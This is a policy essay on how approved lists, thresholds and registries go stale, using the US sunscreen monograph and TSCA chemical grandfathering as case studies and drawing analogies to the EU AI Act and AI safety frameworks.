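# How fixed lists of approved substances go stale, and what that means for AI safety standards

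## Approved lists, thresholds and registries: the basic ideas

An approved list, or allowlist, is a list of things that people may use or sell without individual permission. Governments keep such lists for sunscreen ingredients, food additives and many other substances. This saves work, because officials judge a substance once and every manufacturer can then rely on that judgement without a fresh review. But the list usually stays in force long after officials made their judgements. In the meantime, chemists make new substances, toxicologists learn more about old ones, and companies find ways to sell products without going through the list.

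Lawmakers and companies now write rules for artificial intelligence that also fix a judgement in place. They set an amount of computation above which extra duties begin, describe a dangerous ability, open a register of systems or adopt a technical standard. Few of these are approved lists in the strict sense, so the terms need defining before we can draw lessons for AI from the rules on sunscreen or food.

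### The parts of an approved list

An approved list has three parts: entries that name things, conditions on each entry, and a default rule for anything not listed. For example, a primary school that controls snacks because a pupil has a nut allergy might list a particular brand of oat bar, on the condition that it arrives in its sealed wrapper. The default rule might be that any other snack stays in a child's bag unless the teacher agrees to it.

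The name determines how much a single approval covers. If the manufacturer changes the recipe but keeps the brand, the school's approval of the old bar also covers the new one. The conditions limit an approval to the circumstances in which someone judged the item safe, since an ingredient that is harmless at a low concentration may be harmful at a high one. The default determines who bears the burden when nobody knows whether something is safe. Where unlisted things need permission, anyone with a new product has to produce evidence before selling it, and buyers go without in the meantime.

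Unlike an approved list, a denylist names what is forbidden and allows everything else. Airports publish one for hand luggage. A dangerous object that nobody has thought of is allowed through security until someone adds it to the list.

A threshold is a numerical limit on one measurable quantity, rather than a list of named objects. Drivers just above and just below a speed limit are treated differently, although the danger is nearly the same. A threshold works to the extent that the quantity tracks the danger. A technical standard describes how to make or do something. The standard for household plugs gives the size and spacing of the pins, so that a manufacturer who follows it gets a plug that fits the socket. Under some laws, a company that has followed the standard counts as having obeyed the law.

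A registry is an official record of things that someone has filed, assessed or cleared, so an entry doesn't always mean approval. A car's entry in the vehicle register, for example, shows that the owner has filed some details, but not that the brakes work. A registry is an approved list only when officials assess each thing before entering it and the law bars anything that isn't entered.

### Two ways to be stale

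A list can be stale because it lacks good entries or because it keeps bad ones. In the school's case, a safe new snack may wait years for approval because no teacher has time to review it, or the oat bar may stay on the list after hazelnuts are added to its recipe. Regulators added nothing to the US list of sunscreen ingredients for decades, and it is the standard example of missing entries. Old food additives that nobody has re-examined are the usual candidates for bad entries.

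An out-of-date list can lack a good entry or keep a bad one, and these two errors differ in who notices them and what would help. A missing entry harms people who would have been better off with a product that no shop sells. That harm is hard to see, but the company that wants to sell the product has a strong incentive to complain. A bad entry does harm through an officially approved product in daily use, and the companies that sell it have a strong incentive to keep quiet. An expiry date can remove a bad entry but can't add a missing one. Faster admission helps only with missing entries, and if reviews become careless, it also lets in more bad ones.

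A list is stale when its contents are out of date. Ossification occurs when officials have the legal power to change the list but in practice do not, even though knowledge or technology has moved on. A list may be stale for some months while a regulator works through the evidence, without the process having ossified. A separate problem is that companies may bypass the list, as US food firms can when they decide for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). The list might then be current and still have little effect on what people eat.

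The same terms apply to the other instruments with some adaptation. A denylist is stale when it omits a new danger, and a numerical limit is stale when the unchanged number now covers harmless things or misses dangerous ones.

### The European AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Many of the AI examples come from the European Union because its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), published in July 2024, uses nearly every instrument described so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. (A model is the trained program, and a system is the product that a company builds around it.) The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),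 it postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act contains a denylist. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine forbidden practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Legislators used the Omnibus to add the ninth, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force. Other laws could apply to "nudification" apps in the meantime, but the Act did not yet ban them by name, a gap one expects from a denylist.

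### The AI counterparts

**Training compute** is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Floating-point numbers are the form of scientific notation in which computers usually store fractions and very large values. A compute threshold is a limit on training compute above which a model falls under extra rules. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. One advantage of such a threshold is that training a large model takes so much planning that its developer can tell beforehand whether it will cross the line, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities before it exists. The drawback is that compute measures the arithmetic used to train a model, while the rule exists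 because of what the model may do.

**Capability thresholds** are meant to describe the danger directly. They come mostly from the safety frameworks that AI companies write for their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company judged its Astra model to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding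 each step.

A described ability of this sort leaves more to judgement than a number does, and the company making the judgement can also rewrite the description. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and a substantially different third version in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

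**Model registries** are official lists of AI models that someone has filed, assessed or cleared for release or use. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is an EU database of high-risk systems rather than models. Providers must also register certain systems that they have judged not to be high-risk. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but legislators kept it in simplified form. For those systems, the entry records the company's own assessment and not a clearance, much as the vehicle register records what an owner has filed.

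**Harmonised standards** are European technical standards with a special legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard on some requirement of the law, such as risk management or human oversight.
2. Experts on the bodies' committees draft it. Commission officials attend as observers and do not write the text.
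3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on the law presumes that a product which follows the standard meets the matching requirement, and a public authority that thinks otherwise has to prove it.

The list of references in the Official Journal is the closest thing in the AI Act to an approved list, though it lists standards rather than models. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet only the legal requirements that the standard covers. It may comply by other means, but it then has to show that it meets the requirements.

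So far the list is very short. The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. It sets requirements for the internal procedures of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. Its presumption of compliance began in October, when the other standards were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no such presumption.

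The Omnibus cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Commission had wanted to tie the new high-risk dates to the standards' readiness, but Paul Weiss notes that the legislators instead chose fixed dates, which will apply whether or not the standards exist by then. The list of standards is therefore missing entries, but it is also very new, so the gaps alone cannot show whether it will go stale as the older lists did.

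### The argument by analogy

The case for worrying about AI rules on the strength of what happened to substance lists can be set out in four steps:

1. Fixed lists of approved substances failed in identifiable ways.
2. Certain features of those lists caused the failures.
3. AI rules share those features.
4. So AI rules will fail in the same ways, unless their designers build them differently.

Arguing from past cases is a recognised method in this field. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes historical comparisons among the kinds of evidence that AI policy should draw on, partly because the science of evaluating AI is still immature. It also calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to allow for changes to the threshold values and, if necessary, to what is measured. This advice assumes that the danger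 is real and that design can reduce it. Each step of the argument needs its own support, and different evidence would overturn each.

Regulators may have reviewed the candidates and rightly found none worth adding, so an unchanged list is not enough to show that the lists failed. That claim would be wrong if the missing ingredients turned out to be unsafe or no better than those already on sale, a proper re-examination of the oldest entries found nothing wrong with them, and the ingredients that companies cleared for themselves proved as safe as those that officials had reviewed.

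The claim about causes is harder to establish. The suspected features include entries with no review date, lighter treatment for products already on the market, a company's power to decide its own status, and numbers written into law. But a list could also go stale because the agency has too few staff or the market is too small to repay the cost of testing. If other lists with these features have stayed current, or lists without them have also gone stale, the features are probably not the cause.

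One can test the claim that AI rules share these features by checking whether officials have the power to update the rules and whether they use it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, for instance, requires the Commission to amend the EU's compute threshold when technical change makes it necessary, and regular use of that power would count against the claim. A different default would also count against it. A rule that lets unlisted things go ahead cannot keep good products out as the sunscreen list did, though it may still let bad ones in.

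The conclusion could be wrong even if the premises are right, because AI may differ from chemicals in some way that breaks the link between the features and the failure. Speed is the obvious candidate. Fast progress may make a fixed rule obsolete sooner, or it may embarrass legislators into revising the rule more often. An AI rule that had all the suspect features and still stayed current for some years would be good evidence against the conclusion. But if every rule that succeeds is counted afterwards as an exception under the words "unless their designers build them differently", no outcome could refute the argument. Anyone who relies on the argument has to say beforehand which features are dangerous.

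## Ossification: why an approved list stops admitting better entries

A substance may wait ten years for a place on an approved list for different reasons, and the length of the wait doesn't show which one applies. The agency may be slow but still working through the file, and will reach an answer. It may have good reason for caution, having found a gap in the file that bears on a real risk and told the applicant how to fill it. Or the list may have ossified, and nothing changes because the procedure is too laborious or the missing evidence is worth too little to whoever would pay for it.

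To distinguish ossification from slowness and caution, it helps to ask whether the agency wants changes that it cannot get through, and whether anyone has a reason to produce the evidence it asks for. The US list of sunscreen ingredients is a good case study because it has shown all three at different times. Congress also reformed it twice in different ways, which gives some idea of what had kept it from changing.

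### Sunscreen ingredients from 1972 to 2026

In the United States a sunscreen is legally a drug, because its makers intend it to prevent sunburn. A company can sell a non-prescription drug by getting that one product approved, or by following an over-the-counter (OTC) monograph, the rulebook that lists the permitted ingredients, doses and labels for a whole category. *An Unofficial Legislative History of Over-the-Counter Monograph Reform* (Guo, Kingham and Spangler, 2021) dates the monograph system to 1972, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up a procedure for classifying such drugs as "generally recognized as safe and effective". Almost the whole market came to depend on it. Companies sold more than 100,000 products under monographs and about 400 under individual approvals, according to FDA figures in *Sunscreen* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO),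 which audits federal agencies for Congress.

FDA added avobenzone and zinc oxide to the sunscreen list in the late 1990s, bringing it to 16 ingredients. FDA published a final monograph in 1999 but suspended it before it took effect, because the agency had not settled how companies should test and label protection against UVA, the ultraviolet radiation that penetrates the skin more deeply. So for nearly two decades the list had no formal force, and FDA took no action against sunscreens that used the 16 ingredients and met its other requirements.

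In 2002 FDA created an application process for ingredients that were not in US products when the monograph system began. An applicant first had to show a substantial sales history, including at least five continuous years on the market, usually abroad. FDA then invited data on safety and effectiveness. Companies filed eight sunscreen applications by 2009, and all of them passed the sales-history stage within 17 months. FDA took much longer to respond on safety and effectiveness, according to dates GAO collected.

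| Ingredient | Application filed | FDA's initial answer | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiloxate | August 2002 | February 2014 | 11.5 |
| Octyl triazone | August 2002 | June 2014 | 11.8 |
| Enzacamene | August 2002 | February 2015 | 12.5 |
| Bisoctrizole | April 2005 | September 2014 | 9.4 |
| Bemotrizinol | April 2005 | November 2014 | 9.6 |
| Diethylhexyl butamido triazone | September 2005 | February 2014 | 8.4 |
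| Ecamsule | September 2007 | February 2015 | 7.4 |
| Drometrizole trisiloxane | January 2009 | August 2014 | 5.6 |

FDA found the data insufficient in all eight applications. It issued six of those findings in the nine months before Congress passed the Sunscreen Innovation Act in November 2014, so the prospect of legislation may have helped prompt them. The Act set deadlines for FDA's reviews and let the agency decide on new sunscreen ingredients by administrative order, which involves fewer stages and less outside review than writing a regulation. FDA met the review deadlines, but all eight applications were still pending in August 2017 because no company had supplied the extra data. Most of the people GAO interviewed described the situation as a standstill.

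The applications had made no progress by March 2020, according to GAO's *Over-the-Counter Drugs* (2020). FDA had also missed the Act's November 2019 deadline for a final sunscreen monograph. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law that also rewrote the monograph system. It replaced rulemaking with administrative orders for all OTC monographs, let FDA charge the industry fees, and put a sunscreen monograph into force by statute.

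On 23 September 2024, DSM Nutritional Products used the new procedure to request approval of bemotrizinol, one of the eight waiting ingredients. FDA issued a proposed order on 12 December 2025 and took comments for about six weeks. It announced the final order in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, on 10 June 2026. Companies may now use bemotrizinol at concentrations of up to 6 percent in lotions, creams, sticks and several other forms, but in sprays only if the propellant never touches the sunscreen. According to FDA, it is the first addition to the sunscreen list since the late 1990s and the first new ingredient in any OTC monograph under the CARES Act procedure. The announcement came just under 21 months after DSM's request and 21 years after the first application for bemotrizinol in April 2005.

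### What held the list still

FDA officials put much of the blame on rulemaking, the procedure by which US agencies write regulations. They told GAO that changing a monograph this way took at least six years. FDA had to publish proposed, tentative final and final monographs, and invite public comments on the first two. Its parent department and the White House budget office also had to review the drafts. At the end of 2019, 47 years after the system began, seven of the original 26 drug categories still had no final monograph in effect.

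The procedure also blocked changes that FDA wanted, so caution cannot explain all of this. In 2015, two FDA advisory committees recommended removing codeine for children from the cough medicine monograph. In January 2018, FDA warned the public that the risks of codeine cough medicines outweighed the benefits for anyone under 18, but manufacturers could lawfully ignore its requests for safety changes until a rulemaking was complete. FDA also wanted acetaminophen (paracetamol) labels to warn of serious skin reactions. The monograph did not include that warning, so a company that added it would have been guilty of misbranding. FDA had to publish guidance promising not to take action against companies that added the warning.

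FDA was also short of staff. In 2014 it had money for 18 full-time employees to do all the review work on OTC monographs, which by its later count covered some 800 active ingredients, or about 44 per employee, not counting new applications. The CARES Act allowed FDA to collect about $22 million in fees from manufacturing facilities in the 2021 fiscal year, plus $100,000 or $500,000 for each request, depending on its type. These fees can pay for more reviewers, but FDA expects a new employee to need about two years to become fully effective.

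These two causes explain why FDA took so long to answer, but nothing happened after it answered because companies were reluctant to do the tests. Their representatives told GAO that the tests would cost millions of dollars or take several years, and that FDA might ask for more afterward. Some companies worried about the reaction to animal testing. And once an ingredient is on the monograph, anyone may sell products that contain it, so the company that paid for the tests shares the benefit with its rivals.

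Suppose, for example, that the tests cost $10 million and the new ingredient brings the industry $5 million a year in extra profit, split equally among ten companies. The company that paid for the tests earns $500,000 a year and needs 20 years to recover its money. If it has the market to itself for the first 18 months, it may earn $7.5 million in that time and recover the rest in another five years. The CARES Act introduced an 18-month exclusivity period for certain products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs*.

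Companies could instead have sought approval for individual sunscreens, which can bring a period of exclusivity. FDA approved four products containing ecamsule that way. But some formula changes then need new approval, and sunscreen makers change their formulas often, sometimes only to add a seasonal scent. Many of the applicants also made only the ingredient and had no finished sunscreen to submit.

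The 2014 Act gave sunscreen applicants administrative orders and deadlines but did not change who would profit from the tests. It produced no new data or ingredients in more than five years. The 2020 law added fees and exclusivity, and one company applied, for the ingredient bemotrizinol. This suggests that faster procedure was not enough without a reason to pay for evidence. However, this is only one ingredient, and the 2020 law changed several things at once. Bemotrizinol may also have been an unusually easy case, since FDA says that little of it passes through the skin.

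### FDA's case for more data

FDA had reasons to ask for the tests, despite the companies' reluctance. When the monograph system began, scientists thought that products applied to the skin stayed there, but they later found that some ingredients reach the bloodstream. Americans were also using sunscreen more often and in larger amounts, partly because health authorities recommended it. FDA told GAO that its safety standard had not changed, but that it now needed more evidence to judge whether an ingredient met it. FDA thought that a history of sales abroad could not replace the tests, because reports of side effects are a poor way to detect a cancer risk from a lifetime's exposure.

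FDA also had a reason to ask for some studies that it would not require for a single product. A monograph entry lets any company use the ingredient in new formulas without further review, and a different formula can change how much of it the skin absorbs.

The most disputed test was the maximal usage trial. Volunteers apply an ingredient at its highest proposed concentration to at least 75 percent of their skin, and researchers measure how much enters the blood. If the level stays below 0.5 nanograms per millilitre and nothing else raises concern, FDA expects to waive certain animal studies. At or above that level, FDA recommends further tests for cancer and reproductive harm. Some company representatives told GAO that they knew of no such trial on a sunscreen ingredient and called the threshold unrealistically low.

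FDA researchers then ran the trials themselves, and the medical journal JAMA published the results in 2019 and 2020. *Practical application of the interim internal threshold of toxicological concern (iTTC)* describes their design. In the first trial, each volunteer applied one of four commercial sunscreens to 75 percent of their skin four times a day for four days. The second trial covered three more ingredients on a similar schedule, but with only one application on the first day. The first trial had 24 volunteers, and *Noninvasive in vivo human multiphoton microscopy* reports that all four products produced blood levels that called for further safety testing under FDA's guidance. For homosalate, an ingredient on the existing list, *Use of Physiologically-Based Kinetics Modelling to Reliably Predict Internal Concentrations* cites levels of 13.9 and 17.9 nanograms per millilitre from two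 sprays in a maximal-use trial, about 28 and 36 times the threshold.

These results do not show that sunscreen harms anyone, because FDA uses the threshold only to decide when to look further. The first trial was also small, and its volunteers stayed out of the sun and heat and did not represent a range of skin types. But the trials established that absorption was worth investigating and that researchers could measure it.

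In February 2019 FDA applied the same reasoning to the 16 ingredients already on the list. It proposed that only two, zinc oxide and titanium dioxide, had enough data to show they were safe and effective. It judged that the risks of two others, aminobenzoic acid (PABA) and trolamine salicylate, outweighed their benefits, and it wanted more data on the remaining 12.

This supports FDA's caution towards new ingredients, but it weakens the case for the list as a whole. Shoppers who could not buy bemotrizinol could still be exposed to poorly tested chemicals, because sunscreens with the 12 unproven ingredients stayed on sale under lighter scrutiny. Some people GAO interviewed thought FDA should also weigh the skin cancers that better UVA protection might prevent. I think most readers of the record would agree that the demand for data was reasonable, but no one had set up a way to get the data.

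### Whether rulemaking in general has ossified

Legal scholars have long argued that FDA's trouble with rulemaking is common to US agencies. The lawyer Donald Elliott called it "ossification" in 1990, and McGarity (1992) developed the theory in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. Agencies originally had only to publish a proposal, consider comments and briefly explain the final rule. Courts then began to demand detailed reasons and replies to every material comment, while presidents and Congress added requirements for economic and other analyses. McGarity (2013) argued in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* that once an agency has been through the expense and turmoil of writing a rule, it has every incentive to leave it alone.

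If the theory is right, agencies should have issued fewer rules after the mid-1970s, taken longer to issue them, abandoned more proposals and used informal guidance more often. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) looked for these effects in 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules from the Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990, comparing those from before 1976 with those from 1976 onwards. The department's main agencies existed throughout that period and regulated subjects as varied as grazing and endangered species.

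The department's output rose by more than half, and it completed nearly 88 percent of its proposals in the later period, compared with nearly 89 percent in the earlier one. But the share of rules it finished within 200 days of the proposal fell from about 80 percent before 1976 to only about 40 percent afterwards. Even so, it completed about 90 percent of the later rules within two years, and only 17 rules in the whole collection took five years or more. Some of the extra time went into writing longer explanations, as the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014.

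Other studies reached similar conclusions. The Yackees' earlier *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural constraints did not generally slow rules down and might even speed them up, though perhaps not for proposals that had already been pending for a long time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules that found hardly any link between White House budget review and how long a rule took.

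Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had tested the wrong claim. Most rules are uncontroversial and go through easily. The theory concerns the hundred or so each year with large economic stakes, and McGarity has since limited it in much the same way. Pierce also objected that the Yackees measured from the published proposal, when much of the work is already done. A study of 90 EPA rulemakings found that they took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. Pierce used that ratio to suggest that a rule which took two years in the Yackees' data might have taken more than seven. His estimate is doubtful because the ratio comes from rules on toxic air pollution, while the Interior Department's rules included many on hunting and park management. But his objection to the starting point is sound, and the Yackees acknowledge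 the gap. They also could not count rules that an agency never proposed because it expected a fight.

FDA took more than nine years to give its initial answer on the first application for the sunscreen ingredient bemotrizinol, and a study that began with the proposal would have missed all of that time. But one case is not enough to support a general theory, and Pierce concedes that most studies of high-stakes rules cover only one or a few of them. The Yackees' figures also allow a simpler explanation, that the number of rules an agency issues may depend on its budget. The two large Interior agencies whose budgets shrank issued fewer rules, and the two whose budgets grew issued more. On this evidence, rulemaking as a whole has not ossified, though particular lists can, especially where the stakes are high, staff are few and evidence is expensive.

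### The delay in generations of AI models

How much a slow procedure matters depends on how fast the things on the list change. Suppose a regulator keeps an approved list of AI models, each new model needs its own entry, and developers replace their models every six months. To find how many generations behind a newly approved model will be, divide the length of the review by six months:

- A rulemaking of six years leaves it 12 generations behind.
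- An administrative order that takes two years leaves it four behind.
- Bemotrizinol's review of nearly 21 months leaves it three to four behind.

Requiring five years of sales elsewhere, as FDA did under its 2002 procedure, would add another ten generations. The regulator would have to finish each review in six months to stay within one generation. FDA needed almost 15 months under its reformed procedure just to reach a proposed order. If developers replaced their models once a year instead, the generation counts would halve.

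The number of generations a list is behind measures how old its approved models are, not how dangerous they are. A list that is 12 generations behind keeps people on worse models if newer ones are safer, but the delay may protect people if newer ones are more dangerous, and a regulator might then reasonably want some of it. With sunscreen, people concerned about skin cancer complained that slow approval kept out ingredients that might protect better. Newer AI models could turn out to be safer or more dangerous, so a long delay would not by itself prove that the list had failed.

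Fast replacement would also weaken the incentive to pay for tests. Some sunscreen companies told GAO that they would rather spend money on a newer generation of ingredients than on the old ones in their applications. The incentive would be even weaker for an AI developer, because its model might be obsolete before the approval arrived, and 18 months of exclusivity would outlast three generations of models. But rivals cannot usually sell a company's model just because a regulator has listed it, as they can with a sunscreen ingredient. Companies are more likely to benefit from work that others paid for when anyone may download and adapt a model, or when the work produces a technical standard that every company can use, such as Europe's delayed standards for AI.

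## Grandfathering: why the oldest entries get the least scrutiny

While bemotrizinol waited to be added to the US sunscreen list, the ingredients already on it stayed on sale with less supporting evidence than FDA required for new ones. Safety laws often grandfather existing products, which means letting them continue under older requirements, or none, when a new rule begins. US food law did much the same for ingredients in use before 1958.

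Lawmakers usually defend grandfathering in one of three ways. They may appeal to fairness, since a company that built a factory under the old rules could not have planned for the new ones. This justifies giving the company time to recover its investment, but not exempting it forever. They may also say that an agency with a few dozen reviewers cannot examine everything on sale on the day a law begins. That justifies a queue, as long as the law requires someone to work through it. Or they may say that the law could not pass without the exemption. Existing companies have lobbyists and employees who vote, which gives them political influence that companies that might one day make something better lack.

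Any of these may be a sensible reason to exempt old products, but none implies that the products are safe, so the effects of an exemption need separate evidence. US chemicals law provides a good deal of it, because Congress grandfathered almost an entire industry's products at once.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over industrial chemicals and required it to compile an inventory of those already in commerce. About 62,000 were in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could go on making them without testing them or asking permission. Anyone who wanted to make a chemical not on the inventory had to notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand, which gave the agency a chance to object.

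Even for new chemicals, the review was not very demanding. GAO reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that companies did not have to test a chemical before submitting it, and only about 15 percent of the notices included health or safety test data. The reviews still led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted, about 11 percent. Over the same period, EPA required testing for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 and banned or limited only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. This gap probably has more to do with how the law treated the two groups than with how risky the chemicals were.

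The law made it hard for EPA to test or restrict the old chemicals. Before EPA could order tests, it generally had to show either that companies made a chemical in large amounts and exposure was substantial, or that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, but it often needed the test results to show that risk. To restrict a chemical, it had to establish an unreasonable risk and choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

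EPA tried to meet that standard with asbestos, a group of fibrous minerals that manufacturers used in insulation, pipes and brakes. Inhaled asbestos fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA issued a rule to ban almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the rule would cost between $450 million and $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future benefits.

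In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down most of the rule. The judges found that EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing and had not properly considered the measures in between, although the Act required the least burdensome one. They also faulted EPA for neglecting the dangers of asbestos substitutes, and thought some of the bans would cost far too much for what they achieved. EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save three lives, or $43 million to $76 million per life.

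The court may well have been right about the pipe. But it let EPA keep the ban on new uses of asbestos, so companies could go on selling most of their old asbestos products while being barred from introducing new ones. EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under this part of the Act before Congress reformed the Act in 2016.

American use of asbestos fell anyway, from about 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Lawsuits were an important reason. Mesothelioma is rare in people who were never exposed to asbestos, so victims could often identify the cause and sue. Few other chemicals cause such a recognisable disease, so lawsuits are less able to make up for weak regulation of them.

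### The 2016 reform and its results

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which became law in June 2016, removed the "least burdensome" requirement. It required EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, though not when choosing how to regulate it. The act also let EPA order tests without first writing a regulation, and required it to reach a decision on each new chemical before a company could start production.

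The reform also created the queue that the 1976 Act lacked. EPA had to begin with ten existing chemicals and have evaluations of at least 20 high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019. It had three years to finish each evaluation, or three and a half with an extension.

By the end of January 2025, EPA had finished evaluating 14 chemicals: the original ten, plus formaldehyde, a flame retardant called TCEP, and two phthalates, which make plastics flexible. Most of the first ten evaluations were late, and EPA did not complete the second part of its asbestos evaluation until November 2024. It also issued final rules on five chemicals in 2024. One rule, issued more than 32 years after the court's decision, banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos US companies still imported. The rule gives some chlorine manufacturers up to 12 years to convert their plants.

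Companies told EPA that about 40,700 of the roughly 86,000 chemicals then on the inventory were still in commercial use. If EPA always had 20 evaluations under way and finished each in three years, it would need about 6,000 years to evaluate all 40,700. Most probably do not need a full evaluation. But at that speed, a company whose product is not near the front of the queue has little reason to expect a review.

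Lawsuits can delay the results further. The Fifth Circuit did not decide *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, a TSCA case with a 2024 docket number, until 15 September 2026 (Bergeson, *The East Fork Decision*, 2026). Congress was also reconsidering TSCA. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it, saying the changes would expose children to toxic chemicals (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

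### How lighter rules keep old products in use

So far the old chemicals have simply escaped attention. Grandfathering can do further harm by giving people a reason to keep an old product they would otherwise have replaced.

Suppose an old power plant emits ten tonnes of a pollutant a day. Replacing it with a new plant would save the owner $10 million a year and cut emissions to six tonnes. If the law requires new plants to install equipment that costs $8 million a year and cuts emissions to three tonnes, the owner still gains by building, and emissions fall to three tonnes. If the law instead requires equipment that costs $12 million a year and cuts emissions to one tonne, the owner keeps the old plant and emissions stay at ten tonnes. The stricter rule leads to more pollution because the old plant is exempt from it.

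The economist Howard Gruenspecht made this argument about cars in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982). Tighter emission standards raise the price of new cars, so people keep their old ones longer. His simulations suggested that a tighter standard could increase some emissions for several years before newer cars replaced the old ones.

Later evidence confirms the effect, though it is usually smaller than that. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), Jacobsen and van Benthem found that a 1 percent rise in a used car's value reduced the scrapping rate in the United States by about 0.7 percent. In their model of fuel economy standards, 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings disappeared because old cars stayed on the road.

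Power plants are a more troubling case because they last longer. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its later amendments set strict standards for new plants and much lighter ones for many existing plants, partly because Congress expected the old plants to retire soon. According to GAO's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012), units that had begun operating in or before 1978 still produced 45 percent of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, along with 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide and 64 percent of the nitrogen oxides. For the same amount of electricity, they emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as the newer units.

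These figures show how much old plants can matter, but not how many would have closed under equal rules. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue addressed that question in *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), using data on 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They found that stricter rules for new plants made the utilities keep their equipment longer, but they found no significant increase in emissions as a result. Robert Stavins reviewed this literature in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) and concluded that such rules slow the replacement of old equipment, raise the cost of each unit of pollution control and can make pollution worse.

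Grandfathering also gave owners a reason not to improve old plants, because under a programme called New Source Review, a major modification could bring an old plant under the rules for new ones. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that owners invested less in grandfathered plants when they faced a greater threat of enforcement, but it did not detect an effect on emissions or fuel efficiency. The evidence that grandfathering changes investment is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases total harm.

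Europe's older chemicals rules seem to have created a similar incentive. A 2001 European Commission White Paper estimated that substances on the market before September 1981 made up more than 99 percent of the volume on sale. Companies had to test newer substances once they sold as little as 10 kilograms a year, but faced no comparable requirement for older ones. The Commission thought this had discouraged companies from developing new substances.

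### The AI Act's treatment of existing systems and models

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act also treats products differently according to when they reached the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the changes marked.

| Already on the market | Cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in general | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
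| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Components of certain large EU databases, such as those for borders and visas | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Had to start marking their output by 2 December 2026 |

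The Act's bans apply to both old and new systems. Most of the other provisions give companies a limited amount of extra time to comply, which is roughly what fairness to past investment would justify. Only the exemption for privately used high-risk systems has no end date.

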